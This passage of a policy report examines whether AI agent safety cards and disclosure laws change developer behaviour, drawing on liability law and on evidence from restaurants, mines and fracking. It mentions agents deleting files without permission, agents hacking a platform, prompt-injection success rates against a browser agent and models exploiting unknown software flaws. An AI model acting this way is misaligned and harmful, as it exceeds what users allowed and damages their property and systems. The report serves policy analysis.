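In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a planned second EU law on AI liability, so claims based on carelessness still depend on national law, as Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) explains. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product but doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### When the card reports a 2% failure rate

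Suppose a developer tests an agent on 500 tasks and reports in the agent's card that it deleted files without permission in ten of them, or 2%. A customer on a $20 monthly plan asks the agent to tidy a laptop, and it deletes the family photos. The developer has the same terms that OpenAI had in 2025.

| Route | How the 2% figure helps the customer | How it helps the developer | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
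| Deception | Very little | The claim appears to be true | No violation |
| Negligence | It shows that the developer knew of the problem | It shows that the developer tested for the problem and disclosed it | Depends on how easily the developer could have prevented the loss |
| US product liability | It shows that the design fails in ordinary use | It may count as a warning if the customer saw it | Uncertain, partly because a court may not treat lost photos as property damage |
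| Contract | Very little, because a test result is not a promise | The developer can rely on its terms instead | $240 at most, and perhaps nothing |
| Securities law | Not at all, because the customer is not an investor | It makes it harder for investors to say that the developer hid the risk | No claim |
| EU Directive, if the agent is new enough | It helps to justify a request for internal records | Very little | The customer's best chance of compensation |

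One deletion doesn't show that the card was wrong. At a 2% failure rate, someone who gives the agent 50 such tasks has about a 64% chance of losing files at least once (1 − 0.98^50), if failures are independent. The test is also imprecise, since ten failures in 500 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 3.6%. A deception case would be much stronger if the developer kept advertising 2% after its own logs showed a rate of 6% in real use. It would also be stronger if the developer had advertised an agent that "never deletes anything without asking".

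American courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A company is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. The card gives P as 0.02. If the average loss is $100, the expected loss is $2 per task. A recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days would probably cost much less than that, so a developer that left it out would look careless. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, but a plaintiff with the card would have P, which is normally hard to get.

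Liability also depends on where the developer publishes the figure. If the agent shows the 2% rate on screen before asking for access to the customer's files, the developer has a decent argument that the customer accepted the risk. If the rate appears only on page 40 of a PDF, the customer can still use it as evidence that the developer knew about the risk, but the developer can't easily use it to show that the customer did.

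### Whether liability makes companies say less

A cautious lawyer might conclude that the developer should have left the 2% out. The card gave the plaintiff evidence that the developer knew of the risk and a probability to use in the negligence formula, while the developer could point only to a fairly weak warning. The Lines complaint and California's lawsuit show that plaintiffs do use voluntary disclosures in this way. The US federal rules of evidence address a similar problem with repairs. Plaintiffs generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. No such rule protects what a developer writes in a card.

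But a result left out of a card can still come out in a lawsuit, because the other side can demand internal documents. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that this process could produce a fuller account of what happened at OpenAI. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the case settles before trial. A developer that knew about the 2% and told nobody would also look considerably worse to a jury than one that had published it.

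The more serious danger is that companies will stop running tests that might embarrass them, or stop writing down the results. A court can't order a company to produce results from a test it never ran. Companies may also replace figures with vague assurances, which carry less legal risk under securities law. Outsiders would have trouble noticing either change.

OpenAI has shown little sign of this so far. It published the Astra card, with its 99 figures, more than a year after Raine's parents sued. But nobody can tell what it would have published without the lawsuits, and most of the state cases began after that card came out.

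### Trading disclosure for immunity

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed instead to protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish cards. Her bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), would cover errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. These errors include actions the product takes, so the bill would apply to agents.

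To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card and the product's main instructions before release, and give professionals clear documentation of known failures. It could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for harm caused by the delay. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

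Senator Cynthia Lummis argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), an announcement from her office, that predictable rules would encourage safer development and that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. The bill fits professionals better than ordinary consumers because a law firm, for example, can read a card, try the agent on its own files and decide not to use it. PYMNTS points out that the bill would override state liability law but not state rules on how developers design their systems.

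The trade looks worse if the agent that deletes files belongs to a lawyer. Suppose the developer has published the 2% rate and met the other conditions. If the agent destroys a client's documents, the client can sue the lawyer but probably not the developer. Yet the developer could have added a recycle bin for everyone, and it would have less reason to do so if it were protected from such suits. A court might decide that ignoring such a cheap fix was reckless, but recklessness is much harder to prove than negligence.

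The bill also compares a card with those of "industry peers", which is a low standard if the peers publish little. In the AI Agent Index, only five of 30 agents came with results from the developer's own safety tests. VentureBeat expected industry lobbyists to ask for wider rights to redact and public-interest groups to ask for shorter deadlines. That debate has made little progress, since PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee, and its intended effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

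A narrower version could stop plaintiffs from using a published failure rate alone as proof of negligence, while still letting them sue over a failure the developer could have prevented cheaply. Developers would have less to fear from publishing the 2% failure rate but would still have a reason to reduce it.

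## Whether disclosure changes behaviour in other industries

Publishing a 2% failure rate could push a developer to lower it even without a lawsuit. Customers could choose another agent, investors could sell their shares, campaigners could protest, regulators could ask questions, and a rival could publish a rate of 1%. Having to publish the figure might also lead the developer's managers to examine it properly for the first time and discover that the problem is cheap to fix.

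Governments have relied on these routes in other industries for decades, and researchers have measured the results. In the better-known successes, disclosure improved outcomes by roughly 5% to 15%. It has also often failed, and has occasionally made outcomes worse.

### Two views of compulsory disclosure

In 2007, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil published an influential account of how disclosure works. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, summarise it as a cycle. People who receive the information change how they treat the organisation. The organisation expects this, so it improves to have something better to report. Fung, Graham and Weil's model case was the hygiene grade in a restaurant window, which is simple and reaches people just as they decide where to eat.

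*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) concluded from existing research that disclosure laws generally don't achieve their goals. It found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. For a disclosure law to work, lawmakers have to pick the right information, companies have to gather and present it honestly, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it well. If success depends on ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of going right, all ten will go right only about 35% of the time. The paper also argues that disclosure can crowd out better regulation. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) is blunter, saying that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

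The two sides partly address different outcomes. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly ask whether disclosure helps an inexperienced person make a complicated choice, such as a mortgage or a cancer treatment. Fung, Graham and Weil's cycle concerns whether the disclosing organisation improves. A borrower who ignores ten pages of loan terms gains nothing directly from them, but the lender may still drop a term that would look bad in a newspaper.

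### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month, the county had voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. From January 1998, restaurants got a letter grade to post in the window, with an A for scores of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Compulsory hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year.

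The result for scores is less certain than the result for revenue. Every restaurant in the county got a grade at its next inspection, so there were no ungraded inspections from the same period for comparison. Inspectors might also have become more lenient once a low score could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions, and found that the cards cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

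That last figure became famous, but it didn't hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected more data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that nearly 30 jurisdictions had since adopted restaurant grading, and that people had cited the figure in 61% of the debates the paper identified.

The original study compared the change in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California:

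effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two places would otherwise have followed the same trend, and these would not have. In the mid-1990s a salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch, hit southern California much harder than the north, and it was fading just as the grades arrived. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, salmonella cases fell from 20.3 per 100,000 people in 1997 to 12.0 in 1998, while in Los Angeles they fell from 20.0 to 16.1. Using Orange County as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 4.4 more cases per 100,000, which would mean the grades increased illness. One county and one year are weak evidence about the grades, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group.

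Ho and colleagues then ran the original model as though the other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, which none of them had. They estimated a fall of about 24% in those counties, close to the model's 27% estimate for Los Angeles from the same data.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply. They accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That could explain part of what happened in 1998, but not why salmonella was already falling across the region before the grade cards appeared, so Ho and colleagues have the stronger case.

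They did not re-examine the other two findings. Restaurant grades are still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade, and fairly good evidence that scores rise, but not that fewer people get sick. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the programme began to 83% in 2003, but this could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. Ho had earlier studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable.

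Where people see the grade also matters. San Francisco worked with the review site Yelp to put its existing restaurant hygiene scores online. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages cut those intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

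### Mines and carbon emissions

Two other studies looked at laws that made companies republish information that was already public. A disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The same records had been on a government website since 2000, but few people visited it.

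In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines owned by the 151 affected firms with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% more at the affected mines, and injuries by 13% more. The safety gains came with lower productivity, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The percentages come from the working paper, but the published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), finds effects in the same directions.

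Public anger after the disaster might have put more pressure on large, well-known companies even without the new reports. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups did not diverge after that law, which makes the new reports the more likely cause.

The reports probably worked because they combined the records of each owner's mines and brought them to investors' attention. When a company announced that inspectors had found an imminent danger at one of its mines, its shares fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially those that promised socially responsible investment. Investors reacted less to citations that appeared only on the government website.

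Britain made a similar change in 2013, when it required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues compared these companies with listed companies elsewhere in the EU and found that the British companies cut their direct emissions by about 8% more, with no significant change in profit margins. The measurements were unusually good because the study used independently verified data from individual plants before and after the law. However, the data covered only European plants in the EU's carbon trading system. Downar and colleagues had estimated the reduction at 14% to 18% in an earlier draft, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on method.

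*Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026) reviews this and other studies of the British law and concludes that the evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the law reduced emissions. Emissions seem to have dropped once and then stayed lower, probably because companies made the easiest cuts first. The studies also leave out emissions from a company's suppliers and customers, which the law didn't cover and which are usually the larger part of its total.

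Nobody knows why the companies acted. Some investors did sell shares in heavy emitters after 2013, but Witney notes that companies don't closely track small changes in their cost of raising money. Many firms in energy-intensive industries apparently saw a chance to save on fuel. Others worried about their reputation, and many of these had never measured their emissions until they had to. A government that copied the law without knowing which of these reasons mattered could easily leave out the part that changed companies' behaviour.

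### Fracking and local pressure

The best evidence on how disclosure works comes from fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. From about 2010, many American states required drillers to disclose each new well's location, operator and chemicals. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) studied 154,324 wells in 16 states, using public water-monitoring data rather than the companies' own reports.

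The researchers tracked four substances that fracking wastewater contains in high concentrations: bromide, chloride, barium and strontium. After the disclosure rules took effect, concentrations fell by 9% to 14% compared with nearby river basins without fracking, although the fall in bromide generally wasn't statistically significant. There was no such fall in areas with only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. Pollution normally spikes three to six months after drilling starts, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22%. Companies had fewer spills but got as much oil and gas from each well, so they seem to have handled their waste more carefully.

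Local news coverage of fracking's environmental effects increased after the disclosure rules took effect, as did protests and the number of volunteers at anti-fracking groups. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where listed companies owned more of the wells. These places may differ in other ways, so the evidence that public pressure reduced pollution is weaker than the evidence that pollution fell. Still, it suggests that disclosure can work when most residents can't interpret a list of chemicals, as long as a local reporter can.

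### Disclosures that failed

Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Cain describes an experiment in which 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could study the jars closely and gave the estimators advice. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one version, the estimators learned about this conflict of interest.

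*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that disclosing a conflict of interest could make advice more biased, and that the people receiving it didn't discount it enough. The paper suggests that advisers may exaggerate more to offset the scepticism they expect, and may also feel that misleading someone is fair once that person has been warned.

Listeners have trouble correcting for bias even when they know its direction. In a related experiment, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high. The warning made no significant difference to their answers. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosing a conflict of interest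 can reduce trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because people don't want to seem to accuse the adviser.

Students guessing the value of coins differ greatly from companies with lawyers and reputations, and results from real professions are more mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews laws that make drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. One such law, in Massachusetts, reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug. The federal version barely changed average payments, but the money went to fewer doctors, in larger amounts.

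Disclosure can also fail because the information disclosed is false. Since late 2020, Apple has required app makers to state in a standard label what data their apps collect. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, checked about two dozen labels in January 2021 and found more than a dozen that were misleading or wrong. The labels looked much like those on food packets, but Apple said in the small print that it had not verified the information.

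A true figure can also mislead if the discloser controls what goes into it. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie similarly warned that health insurers, if graded, might change their behaviour to get the best grade even where the criteria were wrong.

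### What the successes had in common

Four conditions appear in most of the successes and are often missing from the failures.

| Disclosure | Standard measure | Outside check | Reader who can act | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Points out of 100 | County inspectors | Diners at the door | Lost customers |
| Mine safety records | Violations of one federal law | Federal inspectors | Investors | A lower share price |
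| British carbon reports | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Auditors, and verifiers at individual plants | Investors, customers or staff | Unclear |
| Fracking rules | Location and chemicals, but not pollution | Public water monitoring | Local press and campaigners | Protests and possible bans |
| Conflicts of interest in the coin experiment | None | None | Estimators, who couldn't tell how far to discount the advice | Little |
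| Early app privacy labels | A standard label | None by Apple | Phone users | Little |

The outside check looks especially important, because the app labels had a standard format and their readers could easily choose another app. The fracking case shows that a single common score isn't essential. Drillers didn't have to report how much they polluted, and nobody could easily trace polluted water to a particular company.

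Six cases can't show how much each condition matters, and researchers may be more likely to study rules that seem to have worked. Downar and colleagues also quote a fifth condition from a survey by Hombach and Sellhorn, that managers must be able to improve whatever they have to report. A restaurant can meet this condition by buying a better fridge, for example, but some problems have no comparable fix.

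### How agent safety cards compare

Agent safety cards do poorly on the first condition because two developers' prompt-injection rates are rarely comparable, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every company's report. Gray Swan's shared tests are the closest equivalent to a hygiene score.

Scores can also rise because the test has changed. Los Angeles revised its scoring criteria for restaurant inspections in July 1997, six months before it introduced grade cards, and the average score rose by 8.1 points. That was nearly twice the effect of the cards, and Jin and Leslie presume that the revision made kitchens no cleaner. They could separate the two effects because they had the dates of both changes and thousands of inspection results. When a developer replaces the tests behind a safety card, readers usually don't have the dates or enough results to do the same.

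A safety card is closer to an app privacy label than to a restaurant grade because AI developers mostly grade themselves. Restaurant grades depend on outside inspectors, and Los Angeles County carried out about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The comparison with app labels is a little unfair to safety cards, though, because California can seek a fine from a large developer that lies about catastrophic risk.

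Safety cards do better at finding readers, at least if we count readers other than consumers. The Yelp study suggests that a short warning when the agent asks for a credit card would influence shoppers far more than a PDF. But bloggers, watchdogs and reporters do read cards, and they could play the role that local newspapers played in fracking. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is an example.

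The comparison is weaker when it comes to who bears the harm. A gas well stays in one place, so the people who live near it know it could harm them. An agent can harm anyone whose website or inbox it reaches, so its future victims have no reason to organise. The British carbon law is more encouraging, because companies reduced their emissions even though the damage is spread across the whole world.

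In the mine study, financial reports worked by adding up scattered safety records under the name of the company responsible, but a safety card doesn't add up what goes wrong at the many businesses that build agents on one model. Mine owners also had to report every quarter, and within four business days if inspectors found an imminent danger, whereas AI developers mostly publish safety cards when they release new models.

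Whether a bad result would hurt the developer is the hardest condition to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic have no listed shares yet, so a bad card can't lower their share prices the way a safety order lowers a mining company's, though that may change after they list. Unlike a safety order against a mine, a high score for hacking is an advertisement to security companies as well as a warning to regulators, so disclosing it could even reward a developer for making its model more dangerous.

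Companies also lose little by staying silent. Economists have long argued that voluntary disclosure should spread by itself. The best company reveals its quality, the next best follows so that nobody mistakes it for something worse, and eventually only the worst stays quiet. This requires information that anyone can verify for free and customers who are suspicious of silence. In Los Angeles, customers don't seem to have been suspicious. In cities where displaying the grade was optional, restaurants with a B or C did not earn significantly less than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suspect that residents didn't understand the rules. Customers who don't know that safety cards exist are even less likely to wonder why most agents have none.

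The condition that managers must be able to improve holds for some of an agent's problems but not others. Developers already know how to add spending limits and recycle bins, which resemble the cheap energy savings that British companies found. No developer yet knows how to make a model ignore every malicious web page. Publishing failure rates is therefore more likely to produce better permissions and undo buttons than an agent that nobody can hijack.

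## Whether disclosure changes behaviour in AI

Research on AI disclosure has no equivalent of the studies that measured injuries in mines and pollution from fracking. Researchers have mostly counted documents instead. These counts are decent evidence on whether companies publish more when outsiders monitor them, and weaker evidence on whether companies keep their promises. They provide very little evidence on whether companies build or release AI systems differently, which is what matters to anyone an agent might harm.

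### Scores for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose what they pay data labellers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence in AI that scrutiny produces disclosure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition six months earlier, but the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of just searching for public information. Fourteen did, and they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The companies wrote these reports for the index, so a control group is hardly necessary.

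Some of the new information was easy for the companies to provide. Several developers gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, or explained how they enforce their usage policies. The researchers don't list safety tests among the main areas of improvement.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the indicators and the companies changed. The researchers added new subjects and raised the standard for several old ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, and these got 14, 14, 26 and 32 points. The other nine companies, which were in both editions, fell from an average of about 55 to about 49. That is a fall of about 6 points, compared with 18 for the overall average, and harder indicators could explain some of it.

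Individual companies also differed widely from the average. IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37.

Still, some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to write them in 2025. The pressure that worked in 2024 seems to have weakened quickly, which isn't very surprising, since the only penalty for ignoring the index is a lower score.

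Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Their explanation is a guess based on five companies, but it fits how those companies behave. No 2026 edition seems to be out yet, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition as current in October.

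These averages are a poor guide to safety cards. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. They disclosed risk evaluations more often, though usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a narrower but more relevant audit from November 2026, checked the latest cards and research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for five indicators of how well people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. No company reported on all five, but at least one company reported on each indicator. This suggests that companies mostly chose to leave the gaps, since a rival had usually shown that disclosure was possible.

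### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

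The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 23% instead. The difference comes entirely from whether Palantir scored zero or full marks.)

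A score of zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it. For example, it might protect its model weights very well but not disclose how, for security reasons.

That defence is much weaker for one of the eight commitments, the companies' promise to publish information about their models. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. The AI Agent Index found the same imbalance among agents. Some of the other 11 companies could reply that the promise didn't apply to them, because the commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones and they had released none.

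The overall average is also a bit generous. Companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images even if they made no models that produce either. Many promises were so vague that almost anything could count as keeping them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two people who scored each indicator initially agreed only 76% of the time.

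The bigger problem is that the study has no baseline, so it can't show what the companies were doing before they signed or what they would have done without signing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign early rather than the effect of signing. Scoring the same companies in June 2023, along with a few that never signed, would have made that effect much easier to estimate.

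Evidence from 2026 is more negative. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company got more than a C+ in the July edition of the AI Safety Index. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with shipping a model. The Midas Project collects changes and violations, though, so its record is bound to contain many failures and might never include a company that quietly delayed a model to keep a promise.

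### Releases that changed after a test

Companies have changed several releases after a bad test result. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using widely inside the company on February 24, 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then gave it to a few partners for defensive work instead of releasing it publicly.

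Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated April 7, attributes this decision to the test findings and says in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The card explained a decision that Anthropic had already made.

The same concern shaped a later product, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public with filters like Fable 5.2's. Anthropic reports that these filters reduce Fable 5's performance on hacking tests to about the level of the older Opus 4.8, even though the unfiltered model does far better.

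Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, went through a similar process over a longer period. In August 2025 the company limited it to 1,000 subscribers. Prompt-injection attacks had succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic said at the time that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before releasing the agent generally.

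Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that when the company repeated its original test on three newer models, no attack succeeded, even without some of the extra safeguards. Anthropic had published a bad number, held the product back and later published a better number from the same test, which is roughly what supporters of disclosure hope for. However, it ran the newer test in Cowork, a different scaffold. A model may also do well on an old test because its developer has had time to prepare for it.

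OpenAI's Astra is the best candidate for a case where a published promise changed a company's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow the release. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities at launch to a small group of testers. But OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach as well as the test results as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

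GPT-5.3-Codex is a more awkward example. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated it as High anyway and turned on the associated safeguards. But the Midas Project's complaint was about this same release, so a test result can lead a company to take one precaution while it argues that it doesn't need another.

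### The test or the disclosure

In each of these cases, the developer ran a test and made its main decisions before the card or announcement came out. We would expect this if disclosure had no effect and the developer simply didn't want to release something dangerous.

But we would also expect this if disclosure had a large effect. A developer that knows it will have to publish a bad result has a reason to fix the product first. Anthropic would have looked reckless if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone while reporting that the model could break into major browsers, though nobody outside the company can tell how much that affected its decision to limit access.

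OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI stopped the release because of internal tests, before it needed to publish a card. But if it had released the model, California law would have required the company to report on it.

Counting such cases wouldn't settle the question either, because outsiders mostly learn about a delay when the company announces it. Announcing a delay can be good publicity if it makes the model sound powerful. Companies have less reason to mention a delay caused by a mundane fault, such as an agent that keeps emailing the wrong person, and no reason to mention a test that should have delayed a release but didn't.

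Companies' own explanations deserve some weight, but not much. OpenAI credits its framework with guiding its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. That is plausible, but a company will want to say that its safety policy works.

There is good evidence that tests have changed releases, and some evidence that published promises have helped. It is much harder to find a case in which a developer changed an agent because readers objected to something in its card. The criticism of Google and xAI, for example, was about missing cards.

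### Model cards and downloads

A card could also affect developers through their users, if people prefer models that have one. In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most of the heavily downloaded models had cards, but that could be because popular models attract careful developers. The researchers therefore also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads.

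This is one of the few experiments that changed a card and measured the effect, but it is small. More downloads also don't show that people made safer choices. A detailed card makes a model easier to use, so people may have downloaded these models because they now had instructions.

If the effect is real, it gives developers a commercial reason to write a card, but not necessarily to include bad news. Developers most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. They filled in the section on training most consistently.

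### New York City's hiring audits

Compulsory disclosure doesn't help much if companies can ignore it. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have the tools independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools. Fines start at $500.

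For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. As with the White House commitments, the missing documents don't prove that anyone broke the rules. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge that for themselves. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses.

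The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Safety cards have the same problem when developers can choose whether to publish them.

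The city did little to check whether companies complied. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of which never reached the right department.

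Ignoring a disclosure law can be a sensible business decision. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this argument about laws on training data. A developer that discloses its data may face a copyright suit that could cost far more than the penalty for not disclosing. An employer that publishes a bad audit likewise gives evidence to rejected applicants. California's SB 53 is stronger than the New York City law because its penalties are much higher and it doesn't rely on job applicants to notice a missing document. But it still depends on an attorney general having the time and expertise to check.

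### How to measure the effect of cards

A natural way to study SB 53 would be to compare companies just above its $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it:

effect = average outcome just above the threshold − average outcome just below it

If companies just above and just below the threshold are otherwise similar, any sudden difference between them is probably due to the law. Outside tests would have to measure the outcome, such as how often an agent spends money without permission, because a company's own card can't be used to judge whether cards work.

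There are far too few companies to compare those on either side of SB 53's threshold. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight, and most of them, such as Google and Microsoft, are far from the threshold. Even with six similar companies on each side, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were at least 1.8 standard deviations, or about 35 points out of 100 on the scale that Wang and colleagues used.

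The law may also have changed companies' behaviour too little to measure. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that the companies the law covers are "basically already doing these things".

Researchers could instead compare different risks within the same company, such as catastrophic risks, which SB 53 covers, and unwanted purchases, which it doesn't. If outside testers had access to old and new versions of each agent, they could check whether the risks covered by the law had fallen faster than the others since January 2026. This would need fewer companies. However, the Hugging Face breach also pushed developers to work on hacking more than on unwanted purchases, so researchers could mistake an effect of the breach for an effect of the law.

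An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could recruit many agent builders, perhaps through a platform that hosts their products, and randomly assign them to three groups.

| Group | What the researchers do | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | Test the agent but tell nobody the results | How much agents improve anyway |
| Private results | Give the results only to the builder | Compared with no feedback, the effect of knowing the results |
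| Published card | Give the builder the results and publish them on a date announced in advance | Compared with private results, the effect of disclosure |

Six months later, the researchers would test every agent again on new tasks of the same kind. Announcing the publication date in advance would give builders time to fix problems before anyone sees the card, so the experiment would measure the effect of expecting publication. That effect cannot be observed in the cases of Mythos Preview and Astra.

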